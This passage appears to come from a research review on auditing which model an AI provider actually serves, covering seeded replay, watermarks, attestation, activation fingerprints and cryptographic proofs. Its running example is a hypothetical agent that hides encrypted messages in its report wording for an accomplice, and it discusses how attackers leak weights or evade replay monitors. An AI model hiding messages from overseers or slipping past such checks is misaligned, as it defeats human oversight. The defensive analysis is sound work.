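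Audits also have to tolerate providers who run the right model in slightly different ways. Bruckner's data include 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. The typical distance within these pairs was 0.227 on his scale, compared with 0.140 for two samples of one model and 0.463 for two different models. But ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 same-model pairs as different, and attributed the differences to quantisation and to the low-level code that runs the calculations.

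A test can flag a provider because of a trivial difference in its outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the older position-by-position test flagged one provider of a Mistral model every time, while their own test flagged it 19% of the time. The provider was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the position-by-position test flagged the provider 21% of the time.

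Miao and colleagues kept the advertised model but changed its configuration in 26 ways to measure how often such changes trigger their audit. A DeepSeek model passed at most 1% of the time when asked for direct answers or for answers in JSON, a standard data format. A Claude model passed at least 69% of the time under changes they classed as minor, and never under most of the large ones.

An auditor can avoid these false alarms by accepting every configuration that an honest provider might use, but this makes the test less sensitive. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, with thresholds wide enough for a range of temperatures, penalties and default instructions, adapted versions of the 2024 test and the rank-based test never detected a provider who substituted 10% of 200 answers. Both had done well against a single fixed reference.

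*API-TAIL* recovers some of this power by distinguishing honest changes in settings from partial substitution. A change of temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less likely under the advertised model, whereas a substitute adds a few very unlikely answers to an otherwise normal batch. The audit first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. It flags a provider when that count exceeds a threshold of five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request. It flagged each of 26 honest services less than 7% of the time. For 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

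The wide tolerance still lets some deviations through. On short answers, services running 4-bit copies almost always passed. The audit also had almost no power in one setting, where the developer's own platform served long answers from an earlier release of the advertised Qwen model. It detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the auditor had 400 answers and a quarter of them came from the earlier release. But a narrower tolerance can cause false alarms. When the researchers left repetition penalties off the list of honest settings, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

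### Why "not rejected" does not mean "equivalent"

These tests assume that the two distributions are equal and reject that assumption only if the data would be very surprising under it, so a pass means only that the data were not surprising enough. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers that used the 2024 test, says that a pass should not count as certifying faithful service, because the test compares only the samples it evaluates.

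One reason an audit can miss a substitution is that it collects too little data. If a provider reroutes one request in a thousand to another model, there is a 78% chance that the advertised model answers all 250 requests of an audit, in which case no statistical method can detect the substitution from those answers.

What a test can detect also depends on how it reduces text to something countable. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare answers by meaning, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" counts as nearly the same as "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". They state that a pass doesn't imply identical output distributions. Ignoring the wording is sensible for a doctor who cares only about the recommendation. But a test like this would hardly detect the agent that overuses "The job is done",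 because all three status reports mean the same thing.

A provider that recognises an audit's prompts can use the advertised model to answer only those. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the prompts secret only delays this. An agent can also change after an audit, so passing in August is little evidence of how it will behave in September.

An auditor can support a weaker claim than equality by stating how large a difference the data still allow. If 200 of 1,000 independent reports are Cs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the agent's long-run share of C is between about 17.5% and 22.5%. More reports narrow this range but never reduce it to a point, so an auditor can use data to disprove exact equivalence but never to establish it. With fewer than 636,000 reports, no test with 5% error rates could detect an agent that wrote C 20.1% of the time instead of 20%, and B correspondingly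 less often.

### Careless substitutes and exact matches

The success of these audits is consistent with the impossibility proof, which applies only when the relative entropy is zero. The DeepSeek providers differed from the developer's service by at least 0.17 bits per answer, more than ten times the mismatch in the status-report example. At that rate, a few hundred short answers are more than enough to detect the difference. As the mismatch shrinks, the required number of outputs grows without limit, so the audits' results don't suggest that they would work at zero.

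The providers in these studies also had little reason to match the distribution closely. A substitute saves money because it is smaller, older or less precise, and the same differences change its answers. Some providers could try to match it more closely. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning taught a weaker model to imitate a stronger one well enough to fool fingerprinting audits. But to pass an audit, the weaker model only has to imitate the stronger one on the questions the auditor asks, so new questions can still expose it.

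Bruckner argues that a provider who matched the advertised model's answers to arbitrary prompts would in effect be running that model, and so would have nothing to gain. This is a good argument when the motive is saving money. It doesn't apply to an agent that runs the right model but chooses its words with an encrypted message instead of fresh random numbers, because that agent doesn't need to save on computing.

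## What do a secret key or the sampling seed add?

Only the key lets the accomplice read the hidden message in the status reports. An auditor with the same key could catch the agent almost at once. The reports alone would still provide no evidence, but by the chain rule the key can add some.

The agent described earlier picks each wording using a secret number from 1 to 4. An auditor who can compute these numbers from the key finds that every report matches its number. A faithful agent would match ten times in a row only about once in 18,000 attempts.

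An accomplice has a strong reason to keep the key secret, so auditors can't count on finding it. But an honest operator can use its own key the same way to recognise text from its own model.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a model's operator later identify text the model wrote. Early watermarks for language models changed word choice enough for a careful user to notice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) presents a scheme designed to avoid this. No efficient program can distinguish the watermarked model from the original without the secret key, even if it chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. The operator can use the key to recognise the model's text, and text written without the key is almost never mistaken for the model's.

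The scheme needs a secret key, because without one anyone could run the detector and distinguish the watermarked model from the original. The mark also needs some randomness in the output, as a hidden message does.

This is a weaker guarantee than exact equivalence, because an auditor with unlimited computing power could try every key.

The hard part is avoiding detection when someone repeats a question. Suppose the operator of the status-report agent computes each secret number from its key and the job's identification number. If every job is different, the wordings appear in the right proportions and look independent. But if someone asks for a report on the same job five times, the agent uses the same wording every time, which the trusted agent does only about 3% of the time.

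Christ and colleagues solve this by starting each response with ordinary random choices. The software measures how surprising the text is so far by adding $-\log_2 p$ for each token of probability $p$. Once the total is so high that no other response is likely to begin the same way, it combines this opening with the key and uses the result to choose the remaining tokens. Two answers to the same question then have different openings, so the key gives them unrelated random numbers. Short or predictable answers never reach the required total and stay unmarked. If the software waited for 128 bits, a response would need about 85 choices like the one among the three wordings.

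The operator can run the detector without knowing the prompt, whereas an accomplice who decodes a hidden message by recomputing the model's probabilities needs to know it.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses a different construction. The key is a long cycle of random entries. Each response starts at a random point in the cycle and uses one entry per token. Averaged over all possible keys, a single response has exactly its ordinary distribution. But the operator has only one key, and two responses that use the same stretch of it are related. If the key has $n$ entries and each response uses $m$ of them, two responses overlap with a probability of about $2m/n$. Since $T$ responses form about $T^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of overlaps is about

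$$\frac{T^2}{2}\cdot\frac{2m}{n} = \frac{mT^2}{n}.$$

For 1,000 responses of 50 tokens, the key would need far more than 50 million entries to make overlaps rare. Longer keys also slow the detector.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, tried this scheme with keys of 256 and 2,048 entries. They gave each of seven models the prompt "This is the story of" until they had 1,000 responses of 50 tokens, and then counted the different ones. At this length, a model without the watermark almost never repeats itself. With the watermark, the starting point in the key determines the whole response, so the number of different responses can't exceed the number of entries. On average, 1,000 responses should include

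$$n\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)^{1000}\Big)$$

different ones, or about 251 for the shorter key and 791 for the longer one. The test detected both keys on all seven models in every run, and the researchers estimated its cost at less than 30 US cents.

Some other schemes switch the watermark off when a sequence of words recurs, so that repeated questions get ordinary answers, but this switching can itself be detected. Gloaguen and colleagues asked models to choose between two fruits, collected 75 answers with the watermark on and 75 with it off, and compared the proportions of each fruit. At a 5% false alarm rate, they detected the watermark in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the scheme.

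"Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks" reports that its tests found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper names the scheme of Christ and colleagues as one that might escape detection, but did not consider it practical in 2024. The paper's own watermark, based on similar ideas, was harder to detect from outside but also gave the operator who held the key a weaker signal.

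### Fixing the random numbers in advance

An auditor who can't get the accomplice's key can often control the sampling seed instead, and knowing the seed lets them work out which token the software should have picked each time.

A common way to pick an option is the inverse transform. The software lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. In the status report, A covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.75, and C covers 0.75 to 1. If the seed produces the number 0.62, the software picks B. An auditor with the same seed also gets 0.62, so a report that reads A or C must be wrong. Over many seeds, the three wordings keep their usual proportions.

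Many servers use the Gumbel-max method instead, because it runs faster on graphics chips. The software takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the option with the highest total. It makes each random number $g_i$ from a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i), \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i + g_i).$$

This gives the right probabilities because the option with the highest total also has the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$. These values behave like waiting times for three buses that arrive at random, at average rates of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 per minute. Bus A accounts for half of all arrivals, so it comes first half the time.

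In the status report, the logarithms for A, B and C are about −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. If the seed gives −0.31, 1.09 and 0.19, the totals are −1.00, −0.30 and −1.20. B wins by 0.7 over A, the runner-up.

With either method, a known seed leaves only one correct output. An output can't carry more information than its entropy, which is zero here. An agent that replaces its random numbers with encrypted message bits still writes A, B and C in the right proportions, but it matches the wording the seed prescribes only three times in eight, so ten checks would almost certainly expose it.

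The server must have no influence over the seed. If it could choose the seed, or keep retrying until it got a particular result, the choice could carry a message, and every replay would still match.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of check to an extremely brittle watermark. Under replay, every honest output carries a mark that only the holder of the seed can check. Changing a single token usually breaks this mark, whereas ordinary watermarks are meant to survive editing.

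### Numerical noise

In practice, an honest server doesn't always match its replay. Differences in hardware and server load slightly change the model's probabilities, which can change the result when a choice is close. If the random number is 0.7499 and the boundary between B and C is 0.75, the software should pick B, but a rounding error that moves the boundary to 0.7498 makes it pick C. With the Gumbel-max method, a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals.

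To measure this effect, Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. They arranged the responses as a tree that branches wherever the texts diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, about 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama model on their own server, where they controlled the load, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation.

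The auditor can check the text without generating it again by giving the prompt and the full response to a trusted copy of the model, which computes the probabilities at every position in one pass. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating text token by token, and it keeps one harmless mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the copy generated its own text, it would continue from a different token after the first mismatch and soon diverge from the original.

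Token-DiFR, the method in *DiFR*, scores each token that the server returns by subtracting its total from the highest total that the auditor computes using the seed. In the Gumbel-max example, B scores 0, A 0.7 and C 0.9. The auditor caps very large scores, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average, and then averages over many tokens. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest servers matched the replay exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

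The experiments used three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, 300 tokens were enough for a batch from a copy with 4-bit weights to outscore an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting a wrong seed with the same reliability took only about 100 tokens, while detecting that the model's working memory was stored at lower precision typically took 1,000 to 5,000. The tests need this many tokens because a slightly wrong server often still picks the right token more than 95% of the time, and each match provides little evidence.

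*DiFR* also compares this method with a simple output-only test, which averages how unlikely the returned tokens are under the advertised model. A provider who runs a 4-bit copy can adjust the temperature until this average matches the advertised model's, and the test then does little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detects the copy because it checks each token against the seed. It can also detect a switch to 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues mostly missed.

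An auditor who accepts several kinds of honest hardware loses some of this power. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, responses from one type of Nvidia chip differed noticeably from a replay on another. When both chips counted as honest, the standard score could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 at a 1% false alarm rate, even with 10,000 tokens. It also couldn't reliably detect a simulated bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Both the temperature change and the bug became detectable when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Averaging only the most extreme scores also exposed the bug on mixed hardware.

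The auditor needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling code. A company can therefore check its own servers, and customers can check providers of open models, but customers of a closed model can't run a replay. The researchers also haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a widely used shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

At temperature 0 there is no random choice, so an auditor doesn't need the seed. The researchers checked five public providers of a Llama model this way in November 2025. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass such a check by running the right model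 only at temperature 0.

### How much can still get through?

Rinberg and colleagues use replay against an attacker who has taken over a company's server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. They describe this as a game, much like the prisoners' problem.

The attacker and an outside accomplice first agree on a method. The game then generates a seed and a random $n$-bit secret that stands for the weights. The attacker sees both and writes a response. A warden who knows the seed flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and the accomplice recovers the whole secret from it. A secure warden rarely flags honest responses and keeps the attacker's chance of winning at most slightly above $2^{-n}$, the chance of guessing the secret.

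The warden judges each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, the probability that an honest server with normal numerical noise would pick that token from this seed. For the inverse transform, the warden estimates this likelihood by placing a bell curve around the random number and measuring how much of the curve lies over each option. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.62, almost all of it lies over B, so the warden would accept only B. At 0.745, about 69% lies over B, 31% over C and practically none over A, so the warden would accept either B or C.

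This limits every possible method of hiding a message. If the warden accepts any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the attacker's choice there conveys at most $\log_2|A_t|$ bits, so a response that passes can carry no more than

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|.$$

A position carries no information if only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit if two are. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those positions had two, a 500-token response could carry about 10 bits. Without a check, it could carry about 8,500 bits, because a free choice among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens carries about 17 bits.

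The actual classifier also checks how highly the model ranked the token before adding the random numbers, because the likelihood estimates are imperfect. About 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score. The classifier labels a low-likelihood token suspicious if it ranks near the top, and dangerous otherwise. With a cutoff at rank eight, a suspicious token can convey at most three bits.

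The researchers tested four models on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that an attacker who avoids detection can use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. With the check in place, a server that sends out about a terabyte of text a day would need more than 200 days to leak a one-terabyte model, instead of about one day.

It is less clear how many false alarms this would cause. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, while the introduction gives $10^{-2}$%, a hundred times lower. The text of the results doesn't show which is right, and the discussion calls the rate only "minimal". The difference is important because the rate applies to single tokens. If false alarms were independent, 1% per token would flag about 99% of honest 500-token responses, and 0.01% would flag about 5%.

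The limit on leaks also depends on several conditions. The company must keep a complete log of inputs, outputs and seeds that the attacker can't alter. The computer that runs the replay must be secure and must not leak information itself. The attacker must not be able to control the seeds, predict which responses the company will check, or send information another way, such as through response times.

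The company can replay a random sample instead of every response. If the attacker tampers with one response in a hundred, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered response. But a single altered response may show no more mismatches than some honest ones do, so the company also needs a way to combine evidence across responses.

### Combining weak evidence

Raising an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous doesn't work well. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, 250 honest responses of 200 tokens each would produce about five false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this policy in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, using the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine scores from many tokens. At least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses set off the alarm. The policy also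 missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a test that gathers evidence across responses. In their measurements on four models, between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens from honest servers differed from the replay, and between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from finding a mismatch in a single response.

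The size of the gap between the two highest totals is more informative. Honest servers differed from the replay on roughly 10% to 40% of tokens where the gap was smallest and on fewer than 0.1% where it was largest. For each of seven thresholds, the test records whether a response contains a mismatch with a gap above that threshold. It uses 125 trusted responses to put an upper limit $q$ on how often each of these events happens when the server is honest.

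The test then works like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. After each response, the stake changes from $M_{j-1}$ to

$$M_j = M_{j-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)\big),$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda_j$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier responses. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and the bet is 5. If the event happens, the stake grows to 5.5 times its previous value, and otherwise it halves. With an honest server and an event rate of exactly 0.1, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the event happens four times in a row, the stake reaches about 915.

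The test averages the stakes for the seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the result reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the trusted responses gave too low a limit. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the auditor checks the result after every response and never stops. With an ordinary test that has a 1% false alarm rate, an auditor who keeps repeating it on new data will eventually accuse an honest server.

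Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test against an attacker who couldn't see the seed and against one who could. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the deviations to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The researchers ran this attack at three rates, from about 0.007–0.010 hidden bits per token at the lowest to 0.030–0.047 at the highest. For each setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from the same pool of 250.

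| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with a mismatch | Seed unknown to attacker: median responses to alarm | Seed known: streams caught at lowest, middle and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

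When the attacker didn't know the seed, the test caught every stream the attacker produced on all four models and flagged no honest ones. To get this protection, a company has to keep the seed away from the part of the server that the attacker might control, for example by picking the tokens on a separate machine.

When the attacker knew the seed, the result depended mostly on how noisy the honest server was. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had three to four times as many token mismatches as the other two models, and more mismatches with large gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny numerical error might have a larger effect in these models by changing which parts a token goes through, but the researchers point out that four models are too few to establish this as the cause.

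The leak rates that go undetected are too low to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or around 30 responses of the length used in this experiment.

The 1% limit on false alarms assumes that the server was honest during calibration and that the prompts, model and server software haven't changed since. The experiment processed one request at a time. Changes in server load cause much of the noise, so a busy server could produce more mismatches even when it is honest, making an attacker harder to detect.

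The impossibility proof still applies to whatever noise remains. Suppose honest servers with a certain seed pick B 69% of the time and C 31% of the time. A deviating agent that uses an encrypted message to choose between B and C in exactly these proportions is undetectable even to an auditor who knows the seed. The choice can carry at most its entropy, about 0.89 bits. Positions like this are rare, so replay leaves the agent a small fraction of its original capacity. Reducing the noise shrinks that fraction further. *DiFR* notes that software from Thinking Machines can remove much of the noise on fixed hardware, and an auditor with an identical setup could then demand an exact match.

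### What replay reproduces

When an auditor replays a response with trusted weights, a mismatch can reveal that the server used other weights, lower precision or a tampered sampler. Replay can't reveal a problem in the trusted weights, because the auditor's copy has the same problem. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their scheme offers no protection if a model gives away its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

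Suppose the status-report agent has learned in training to write "The job has finished" whenever the customer's file mentions a lawsuit. Anyone who knows this habit can learn about the lawsuit from the report. An auditor replays the report by giving the same file and seed to a copy of the model. The copy writes the same sentence, so every report matches its replay, whether or not the wording reveals something.

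To find the habit by replay, the auditor would need different weights to compare with, such as an earlier version of the model that never learned it. Replaying with that version would produce mismatches in reports on customers with lawsuits, but also wherever the two versions differ for innocent reasons. The auditor would have to work out which mismatches matter.

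## How can an auditor check which model is running?

Customers of a closed model can't run a seeded replay. Other evidence about the system that produced a reply can come from the hardware, a record of the model's intermediate calculations, or a cryptographic proof.

### Why comparing texts is not enough

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies providers who bill for one model and run another. Such a provider can compress the advertised model, send only some requests to a substitute, or recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. It can also withhold data that would help an auditor, such as token probabilities.

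The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. In the experiments, models gave at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" usually changed the answer. Classifiers trained to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version, were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% when telling entirely different models apart. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they vary with hardware and software, and many providers don't disclose them.

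A better test or more data could still expose an 8-bit copy, but not a model with exactly the same output distribution. Cai and colleagues point to hardware attestation, which doesn't depend on the outputs, as a more robust solution.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. It also relies on cryptographic hashes, which are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The design of Cai and colleagues works in six steps:

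1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and hashes its operating-system kernel and start-up files.
2. A program in the start-up files checks the disk, which holds the inference software, against a known hash.
3. The virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to the graphics chip, which has protected memory of its own.
4. The inference software hashes the model's weights and creates a key for secure connections with users.
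5. The processor signs a report on what it has measured, using a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected values and connects using the software's key, so that the provider can't redirect the conversation.

Comparing hashes produces practically no errors, because changing a single weight changes the hash. Protection slows the model modestly. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at a time. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

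The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. This means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). The auditor must also be able to read the inference software. The weights can stay private, but then a constant hash shows only that a model's name always refers to the same weights.

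The deviating agent in the status-report example changes only the sampling step, so a hash of its weights would still match. An attestation report that covers the inference software would reveal the altered sampler. The report would not help if the message came in through something the hashes don't cover, such as random numbers from outside the protected environment.

### Fingerprints of activations

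An auditor who has the weights can check which model is running without special hardware if the provider sends a small record of the model's activations with each reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes this record from the model's last layer, which produces 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest model tested. Every 32 tokens, the provider keeps the 128 largest numbers and their positions. Rounding errors mostly affect small numbers, so the largest ones come out nearly the same on different chips.

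The provider computes a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each an activation value and its position, and sends the coefficients. These take 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the values and positions directly. The auditor replays the finished reply on a trusted copy of the model and compares the copy's activations with those encoded in the polynomial. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The auditor accepts the record if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close wherever the exponents match.

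When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different chips and with different software, at most 28 exponents differed, compared with at least 125 when they ran a different model. Even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests and added about a quarter of a millisecond per token for the provider.

The researchers expect small changes to be harder to detect. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit versions was narrow, and light fine-tuning is harder to detect than a new model. Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. All the activations contribute to this fingerprint, not only the largest. The method detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens as reliably as Token-DiFR, the seeded replay method, does from 300.

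Rinberg and colleagues describe a gap in both kinds of fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows that the text and the activations are consistent with the model, but not that the model's sampler chose the text. A dishonest provider can write any text, run the right model over it once and send the resulting activations. The check passes because those activations are genuine.

The status-report agent would also pass. It writes "The job has finished" because of its encrypted message, but the model's activations for that sentence don't depend on why the agent chose it. To detect this, an auditor needs a separate check on sampling, such as seeded replay. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted computers, combines TOPLOC with a sampling check for this reason.

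### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a calculation without repeating it or having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

The provider first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding depends on the order of the calculations. It then publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each reply, it commits to the intermediate results in the same way and proves that they satisfy the model's equations.

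An auditor can use random checks to verify a large computation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The auditor can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If $C$ is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply the same principle to the whole model. They derive the random numbers by hashing the provider's commitments, so the provider can't choose numbers that would let a wrong result pass.

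Anthropic released a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another and compares the two. The figures for FlashProve's proofs come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
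| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a standard proof covers | One token, chosen at temperature 0 | Every token, the end of the reply and the sampling |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Time to prove | 72 to 94 times ordinary prompt processing | 41 to 50 times running the whole-number model |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
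| How often the top token differs from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% to 9.4% | 13.7% |

Proving times have fallen quickly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the model that FlashProve uses. At its average speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

The auditor has to trust only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, not the provider or a chip manufacturer. Solberg calculates a probability of $2^{-103}$ that a false proof would pass. Sable also covers the sampling step, using a seed that depends on a number from the client. An agent that used an encrypted message to choose its wording therefore couldn't prove most of its reports. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits only open models.

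Both systems prove what the whole-number version of the model does, so the provider has to serve that version. Song proposes checking random pieces of the ordinary calculation instead, allowing for some rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check is acceptable for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it leaves plenty of tokens in which to hide a message.

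### Comparison with an ideal execution

Proving that every reply came from the claimed model takes a lot of computation, but an auditor looking for widespread cheating needs to check only a few. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares those few with an idealised run of the model at full precision.

The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. For every request, the server records the scores behind each choice of token and sends the user a hash of this record along with the reply. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after the reply arrives, when the provider can no longer change the record. A protected program then runs the full-precision model over the same tokens. For each of the $T$ choices, it measures the total variation distance between the recorded probabilities $p_i$ and the ideal ones $p_i^*$. The auditor looks at how often this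 distance is large:

$$\text{share of large gaps} = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{\,i : \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_i^*) > 0.1\,\}\big|.$$

For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, this share was 0.017% when the server used 16-bit arithmetic as claimed and 1.7% when it used 8-bit arithmetic. It was 11% when the server ran a model with 8 billion parameters instead.

A single reply contains few choices, so the audit used strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. It caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of individual 8-bit replies, and between 42% and 99% of replies from a smaller model. Low rates are enough if the auditor checks many replies. Suppose the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the audit catches 1% of those. With 3,000 audits a day, the auditor expects three flags. If four flags in a day trigger an alarm, it has about a 35% chance of going off on any one day and will almost certainly go off within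 a month.

Guo and colleagues estimate that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 per reply. They saw no false alarms in a few thousand requests and extrapolated this figure using a statistical model of rare events, so it is less certain than the detection rates.

Keeping the records slows the server by 1% or less, but an audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one. The prototype runs the comparison in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel. The graphics chips that serve customers need no special protection.

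The method assumes the provider cheats to save money, and it protects less well against hidden messages. In the published protocol, the server draws its own random seed, so the status-report agent could redraw the seed until it produced the intended wording, which would take three tries on average.

### The declared model and the intended behaviour

All these methods support the conclusion that the declared model is running, but not that it behaves as intended. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank whose contractor plants a backdoor in a model for approving loans. Suppose the bank hashes the weights on the day of delivery and declares them its reference model. If it is still running that model a year later, the hash will match, the activations will agree with the bank's own copy, and a cryptographic proof will verify. An applicant who has the backdoor key can still get a loan approved.

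Song also excludes a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning. In that case, the provider has run the right weights with the right instructions, and the proof is valid.

Identity checks are still useful because they connect an evaluation to the system that people use. If an institute tests a model and publishes the hash of its weights, a customer who sees the same hash in an attestation report knows that the institute tested those weights. Without the check, the provider could submit one model for testing and sell another. The check also has to cover the system prompt and the tools.

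### What a mismatch proves

A failed check shows that something differs from the declared configuration, but the cause is often harmless. A hash changes if an engineer saves the same weights in another file format. In the TOPLOC experiments, an honest server using 16-bit arithmetic always failed when the auditor used 32-bit arithmetic and the matching thresholds. Cai and colleagues asked several commercial services 100 questions at temperature 0, and no answer matched the one from their local copy word for word.

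FlashProve shows that an exact comparison can mislead. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary inference against the whole-number version of the same model. None of the replies matched that version's top choice at every position, so a customer who took a mismatch as evidence of a substituted model would have been wrong all 192 times.

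Some harmful mismatches are accidental. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens, and Chinese and Thai characters appeared in answers to English questions. Hashing the weights wouldn't detect a bug like this because the weights are unchanged, and activation fingerprints wouldn't detect it because they don't check the sampler.

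The size of a mismatch is some evidence of its cause. In the IMMACULATE experiments, a smaller model produced several times as many large gaps as 8-bit arithmetic did, and 8-bit arithmetic produced about a hundred times as many as an honest provider's 16-bit arithmetic. But size can't show intent, since an 8-bit copy produces the same mismatches whether the provider announced or concealed it. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the provider to declare its precision, software and model version before the check.

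## What can a model's internals show that its outputs do not?

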